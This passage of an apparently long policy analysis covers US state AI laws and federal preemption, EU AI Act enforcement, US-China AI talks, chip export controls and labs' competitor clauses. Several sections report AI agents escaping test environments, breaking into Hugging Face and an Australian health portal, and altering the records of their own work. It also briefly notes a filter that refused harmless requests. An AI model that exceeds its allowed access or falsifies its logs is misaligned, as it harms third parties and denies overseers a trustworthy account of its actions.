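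Supporters of preemption also argue that American labs complying with fifty legislatures might lose ground to Chinese labs, which answer to one government. But the present laws require only paperwork and, in Illinois, an annual audit. None of them makes a lab wait before releasing a model, so they reduce America's lead very little. The argument would be much stronger if several states each ran their own tests before release. The laws also apply to foreign companies. New York's covers any model that is "developed, deployed, or operating" there, so a sufficiently large Chinese lab selling to New Yorkers would owe the same reports, though collecting a fine from it would be difficult.

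Defenders of state laws reply that the federal government has no replacement for the laws it wants to remove. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Pritzker said before signing SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. He blamed special interests that profit from the lack of rules. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

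An epidemic that an AI system helped to start would not stay in Illinois, and a voter in Texas has no say in what Illinois requires of the lab. This is a better argument for federal law than the cost of compliance. It supports a rule written by Congress, which the FRONTIER Act would provide, but not the December order, which would remove state rules and leave nothing binding in their place.

### Voters and money

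The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidates. They conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

That is a lot to conclude from one question. A voter angry about a local data centre's effect on electricity bills, water or land could have given the same answer as one angry that a model might help make a pathogen. The answer also doesn't show what voters want done, since someone who fears losing the race with China and someone who wants a pause could both say that AI weighed heavily. The Future of Life Institute's May poll asked a more specific question, about testing before release, and found strong support among Republican voters, but people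 often support a safety measure when a pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks.

AI companies and their investors funded political campaigning on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single national framework, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group co-founded by Brad Carson that supports safety rules.

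The result is weak evidence of how voters judged either group. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Democrats gained almost everywhere, whatever their candidates thought about AI. Groups like these can also improve their records by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Better evidence would come from races where candidates from the same party disagreed about AI.

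Fiefia's is the closest to that. In June, four months after the White House letter, he challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn most Republican voters in his district against him. But many local matters affect a state primary, so the result cannot show that his AI bill won him the primary.

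The election's effect on Congress is clearer. Trahan published her change to Section 9(b) 16 days after the election, when her party was about to take over the House and its committees, so she no longer needed Obernolte to get the bill through them. The new majority can stop any preemption bill it dislikes, but it cannot easily pass its own, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats do not have.

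States have fewer obstacles. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and won full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general bring the lawsuits under all three existing frontier laws, so a state that copies those laws will depend on its attorney general to enforce them. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, this time as a member of the chamber where it died.

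## The European Union's rules and American objections

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it trained the model, so American labs have to follow it as well as the state laws. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a model off the market, a power that none of the three state laws provides. European and American companies have lobbied against parts of the Act, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs in response to the EU's technology laws.

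### Duties for the most capable models

A model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 computing operations to train it and it can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Developers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

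The EU's 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU sets no minimum revenue. A lab that learns to train more efficiently will therefore find it harder to fall below the European threshold. But the threshold will also cover more and more companies that are far from the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

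These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act states the duties in only a few lines, so independent experts wrote a more detailed Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show it another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

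The Code's safety chapter requires a company to write a safety framework, much like those the leading labs had already written. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached, and estimate when a model will reach it. The company may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It must also say whether and how governments influence those decisions. This requirement seems to cover requests like the White House's to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

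As under the American state laws, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. But it must give the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of finalising it, and a report on each model before release. It must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for good-faith testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

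A company has two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report a less severe one. It must then update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the problem and submit a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the rules would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers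 and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list either, but the Act binds all of these companies whether or not they signed.

Meta's complaint has some merit. The Act's article on systemic risk requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside testers. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside testers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office accepts only the Code's reading of the law, refusing to sign will do little to reduce a company's obligations.

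### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models, according to the European Commission's help desk for the Act. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

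The AI Office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and it has escalated slowly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty received questions on copyright. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). As a reason to regulate, she said competition between companies had become so fierce that they might release products without enough testing.

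On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the agents that had escaped from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said the two labs had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, which would limit what they could report.

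According to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both labs in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. It has not yet fined a lab under these rules or restricted a model.

If the Commission goes ahead, the labs will have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model is put on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during such testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The Act gives this view some support, since it requires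 developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A lab can reply that this duty begins only once the model is on the market. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Code they signed covers development before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

### What the Act's new timetable delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that helps make decisions in areas such as hiring, credit or policing. The Commission refused. In November 2025, however, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would give the companies much of what they wanted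 on high-risk systems but would not change the duties on frontier models.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
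| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | Not in the Act | December 2026 |

The delay to the high-risk rules mainly helps the banks, employers and manufacturers that use AI, and the companies that sell them finished systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Commission linked the delay to the readiness of the technical standards that companies need to comply. The labs gained a few extra months to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content. In one respect the amendments gave the Commission more power over the labs because, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, they centralised enforcement of the general-purpose AI rules in the AI Office.

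The delay is therefore poor evidence that the Commission yielded to American pressure. The companies that asked for it were largely European, and the missing standards were a reason to grant it in any case. If the Commission had been trying to placate the United States, it would probably have postponed the rules that fall most heavily on American labs.

Not every European business wanted lighter rules. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

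### Tariff threats and the AI Act

The Trump administration criticised the Code when the Commission confirmed it in August 2025, but most of its pressure has concerned the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms may favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content. On 21 July 2026 American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into both laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

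Trump announced an investigation the next day and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the law he would use, lets the president impose import taxes on countries whose trade practices are unjustifiable or discriminatory. A Google spokesperson thanked the administration for its engagement. By late November the government had apparently still not opened the investigation, since Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged Trump to start it formally. The column argued that the new Democratic Congress could not stop him.

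After the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million in December 2025, the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped bring in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Justice Department has since asked an EU court to let it support X's appeal, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*.

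Officials in Brussels disagree about how much American pressure affects them. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* cites a Financial Times report that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American companies for 18 months and divided it over how firmly to apply its rules. One official told the Financial Times that the EU avoids needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure keeps it from opening investigations.

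Both descriptions could be true, since a regulator can open every case it should and still be lenient about the timing or the fine. But in the summer of 2026, the Commission did not back down on the actions that were easiest to check. It fined Google despite Trump's warnings. Its powers over frontier labs took effect nine days after his tariff threat, and it sent the first information requests three weeks later. Such requests are an easy way to look firm, though, and proceedings against two named American labs would be a harder test.

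### How far the rules change what labs do

Legal scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of companies to follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. For frontier models, the effect should be stronger for some duties than for others. A lab trains a model once for the whole world, so when it tests that model for cyberattack skills or secures its weights to satisfy the AI Office, users in Texas and India benefit too. But it can easily vary a filter, a label or a launch date by country.

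Meta has also withheld models from the EU. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, there because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, does not allow individuals or companies based in the EU to use its multimodal models. Meta's main objection in 2024 was to data protection law, not the AI Act, so this is evidence about European regulation in general. Meta also had less to lose than a lab that sells subscriptions, because it gave these models away.

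OpenAI is the clearest example of a lab adapting to the AI Act. It notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), and it wrote its May 2026 governance document partly with the EU's rules in mind. Both steps concern what OpenAI tells regulators, and neither shows that it tested or contained its models differently. OpenAI had signed the Code a year before its agents escaped.

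The evidence from xAI is similarly mixed. It published a risk management framework on 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), less than three weeks after the EU duties began. But it had promised one at the Seoul summit the year before and had already published a draft. Anthropic's framework dates from 2023. The Code largely made the leading labs' existing practices obligatory, which makes it harder for them to stop but doesn't prove that the EU changed their behaviour.

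A small staff may hold back the AI Office more than Trump does. The office has about 145 employees, of whom roughly 35 supervise the most powerful models, according to the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, quoted in Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The job probably needs more than 150, and the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with the labs for staff. In November three policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a lab has used and how its models scored on safety tests.

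## Talks between Washington and Beijing, and the argument from the race

American officials cite rivalry with China when they argue for lighter rules on AI. Yet in 2026 President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, three times, and their governments opened a formal dialogue on the dangers of AI and promised to warn each other of serious incidents. In November, Washington also tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese labs depend on.

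### Three summits

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House fact sheet on the visit covered Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry gave no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to a newsletter on Chinese AI policy (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

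The talks began after four months. On 20 September Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during a round of trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The Biden administration had held one official round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American statement included the point and the Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

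The Washington summit of 23 to 25 September produced the year's only AI agreement that both governments put in writing. It sets up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) closely matches the White House text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. The Chinese list of outcomes includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

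The presidents differed in tone as well. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control" (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

In a speech before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and again called for human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The White House had not released an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*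 appeared a few days later.

Bessent is the only source for the best-known result of the Shenzhen talks. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, found that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump told reporters the same day that the two countries would implement "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He did not list any.

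Bessent described the military agreement in two ways in one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone picked a target, while the second would let a commander order an offensive and leave the drones to choose targets by themselves. The first comes close to the limit on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to give up in February. The second would change little for the Pentagon, which already requires "appropriate" human judgment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement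 would work or be monitored.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (АиФ, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026).

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The experts will have to define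 which decisions need a person, which Bessent left open.

### What the incident channel would need

If an AI agent left running overnight at an American lab broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital's staff would see an attack coming from American servers. Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington could assure Beijing that such an intrusion was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An incident channel would give American officials someone to call.

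Washington and Beijing can alert each other to an AI incident only if they know about it. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its labs to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on. He thought the channel would also need dedicated technical staff. The United States meets only part of the first requirement. The state laws send incident reports to state agencies, and no federal statute passes them to the officials who would alert Beijing. Even the government of Australia, a US ally, did not learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health data portal in June, according to Information Age.

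China's rules have a different gap. Since November 2025, network operators there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Those rules are about harm to an operator's own systems and data, so they are a poor fit for an AI agent that leaves its developer's network and does damage elsewhere.

The governments have not agreed publicly on what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should be reported to both leaders quickly. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

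The receiving side also has to believe the message. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July altered the records of their own work, so a lab's logs might not prove that an intrusion was accidental. Officials could share other evidence, such as network records kept outside the agents' reach, though those might reveal how a lab builds and tests its models. A first call is still useful without proof, because it can stop the other side from retaliating while investigators work.

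### Chips, rented computing and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of these chips, and China cannot yet make comparable ones in similar quantities. In December 2025 Trump allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, which is older than the company's current Blackwell chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, that Chinese companies had ordered few, and that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". Trump has suggested selling Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

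Those who favour selling older chips hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and to deny domestic manufacturers such as Huawei the customers they need to improve. Opponents reply that older chips can still train a strong model if a lab has enough of them. Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips, which weakens both arguments a little, because the companies are apparently neither becoming more dependent nor gaining much computing power. Orders may be low partly for political reasons, since Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025.

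Chinese labs could also use the best chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to close the rental route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the destinations covered and says companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Because the licence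 applies to the chip rather than the rental, the department avoids some of the trouble it had in June, when it treated the use of Anthropic's models over the internet as an export.

China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated what the presidents had agreed. On 24 November, however, it extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted.

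A Chinese lab can also learn from American models without the chips that trained them, through distillation, which means training its own model on their replies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When the US government made similar accusations in April, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called them "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). A large volume of questions from fake accounts is good evidence of copying, but it does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from the copying. Outsiders would need the lab's training records to work that out.

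### How Beijing controls its own labs

China requires companies to get state approval before offering a chatbot to the public, and no American law does. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Content must reflect "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overturn the state. Local authorities announce which services pass. According to headlines from 第一财经, Shanghai added three on 1 June 2026 and Beijing added two on 16 July.

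A technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Developers must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. They must also write at least 500 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. The second test addresses a problem Anthropic had after June, when Fable's new filter refused harmless requests. No American rule limits how often a model may refuse.

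China relies mainly on guidance and promises to address the dangers that most worry American and European regulators. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help make biological or chemical weapons, but companies do not have to follow it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models by attacking them and to set up safety teams. The Chinese lab Zhipu was one of 16 companies that had promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit. The Chinese commitments are about as enforceable as the White House accord, although Chinese companies may have more reason to fear displeasing their government.

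The registration rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to the publication of model weights, so a company can post a model for anyone in the world to download without a government test of whether it could help an attacker. Chinese labs now publish the strongest open-weight models. This conflicts with the aim Bessent announced in May, because a terrorist group can download these models without having to steal them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that month that security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, which suggests that Beijing would find it hard to accept a limit.

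The Chinese state also presses its labs informally. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained. Chinese law lets a company sue a government agency, but no leading lab is known to have gone to court over a registration decision or an informal instruction like this one. In the United States, Anthropic was able to bring its case against the Pentagon before a judge.

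### The size of the lead and the cost of the rules

In November Trump said the United States was leading in AI "by a lot", but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calculated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to fourteen months. The calculation covers only public releases, so it misses any stronger models that labs in either country are holding back. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

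A seven-month lead is long enough to matter in a military contest or a wave of cyberattacks, but short enough for a careless rule to erase. The American rules now in force cause far shorter delays. State laws hold back no releases, and the government's interventions in June kept GPT-5.6 and Fable from the general public for less than three weeks each. A 30-day government review would be a longer delay, but a lab can train its next model while officials examine the last one.

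Nobody has shown that a safety rule has slowed an American lab's progress. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the labs had a very productive year. This is only weak evidence that the law didn't slow them, because they might have done even more without it. But a paperwork requirement would need some unusual mechanism to delay companies with billions in revenue by months, and critics of these laws have not identified one.

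China requires its labs to get approval before launching a public chatbot, and they have fewer good chips, yet they have stayed within months of American labs. Prior approval evidently does not have to cripple an industry. The comparison has limits, since a Chinese lab can publish weights or sell abroad while it waits, and it is much easier to pass a test for banned political content than to prove that a model cannot help make a pathogen.

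The race argument is stronger against Amodei's proposed waiting period. If American labs waited 90 days with each generation and Chinese labs did not wait, three rounds would erase a seven-month lead. This assumes that the two sides advance independently. If Chinese labs progress partly by training on the outputs of American models, less frequent American releases would slow them too. The size of that effect depends on how much they copy, which is disputed.

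Chip controls may matter more to the US lead than any of these rules. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented overseas chips. A company has reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule it wants lifted, but if the estimate is even half right, a government worried about its lead can protect it better with chip controls than by weakening safety rules. Critics respond that the controls push China to build its own chips faster, which would make some of the gain temporary.

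Bessent made a different version of the argument in his CNBC interview. He said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier. A stronger model does help defenders find flaws first. But the American labs' lead did not prevent harm from their own models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal were OpenAI's, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

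### Whether China would match a restraint

The race argument assumes that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Statements by Chinese officials and scholars about the danger give some reason to doubt this. Xi called for human control of AI at both autumn summits. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Before the May meeting, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI safety a shared challenge.

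aisafetychina collected more detailed views from Chinese scholars, who do not speak for the government. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos as a sign of how fast the technology was moving. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that talk of an "AI race" weakens the incentive to be safe and deepens mistrust. She feared that one country could mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack by the other. A paper from her institute, CISS, makes the same point about cyber incidents and worries that AI could give small groups biological capabilities once confined to state laboratories.

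American labs and safety researchers express the same fears, so the two sides have something real to discuss, and they have been discussing it unofficially for years. At the 13th round of a private dialogue in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants worked through risk scenarios and tried to agree on what "loss of control" means, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

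Statements are easy for a government to make, however. China's binding rules deal mostly with content, its commitments on frontier risks are voluntary, and its labs publish their strongest models. A sceptic can fairly conclude that Beijing has not yet accepted the restraint it recommends to other countries. Much the same is true of Washington. Trump said in November that he would accept "reasonable" regulation but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

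The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, under officials whose main business is tariffs and purchases, so American sceptics also worry that Beijing could offer soft promises on safety and ask for better chips in return. Promises that nobody can check may bind the two countries unequally, because an American lab that broke one would have to worry about journalists, departing employees and lawsuits, while a Chinese lab could be acting on the state's orders. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected more controls on Chinese AI whatever happened. Cai said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

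Most advocates of talks want less than the sceptics fear. Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and wanted narrow cooperation, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing models. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and work out the details of human control. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he saw value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan thought Trump's belief in the American lead made him freer to approve talks, but called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

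A warning about an escaped agent or a better method of testing for biological risks helps a country even if its rival cheats, so agreements on these need little verification. Limits on training or military autonomy need more. An inspector cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether it will wait for a person's approval before striking, because an engineer can change the software after the inspection. Reliable records of who approved each strike would help, but no military wants to show those to its main rival.

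A limit on training requires a way to find out what large data centres are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblower programmes, so that if one method failed, another might still catch a violation. Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against someone determined to cheat, and a Chinese lab would have good reason to distrust a monitor built around American chips. Smuggled and domestically made chips would also have to be found and counted. The July letter from lab employees asked the US government to support building such tools. Because that would take years, a government that wants the option of a verified limit later has to pay for the research while it still thinks it is winning.

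## How rivalry is written into the labs' own safety frameworks

A lab that holds back a dangerous model, like a government that accepts a limit on training, runs the risk that a rival may not do the same. Several labs' safety frameworks address this risk with competitor clauses, which set out what the lab may do if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections.

The reasoning behind such clauses depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first unprotected model of some kind raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. A second might raise it only to 12 in 1,000, because most people who wanted such help can already get it. The second model is as capable of harm as the first, but its maker can truthfully say that releasing it changes little.

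### When a rival ships first

Suppose that on 1 March Lab A finds that an unreleased model can help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, a task that otherwise requires one of a few hundred leading specialists. Lab A wants a filter that skilled attackers cannot get around and security good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the model. Neither will be ready until 1 June. On 15 March, Lab B starts selling a comparable model without either safeguard.

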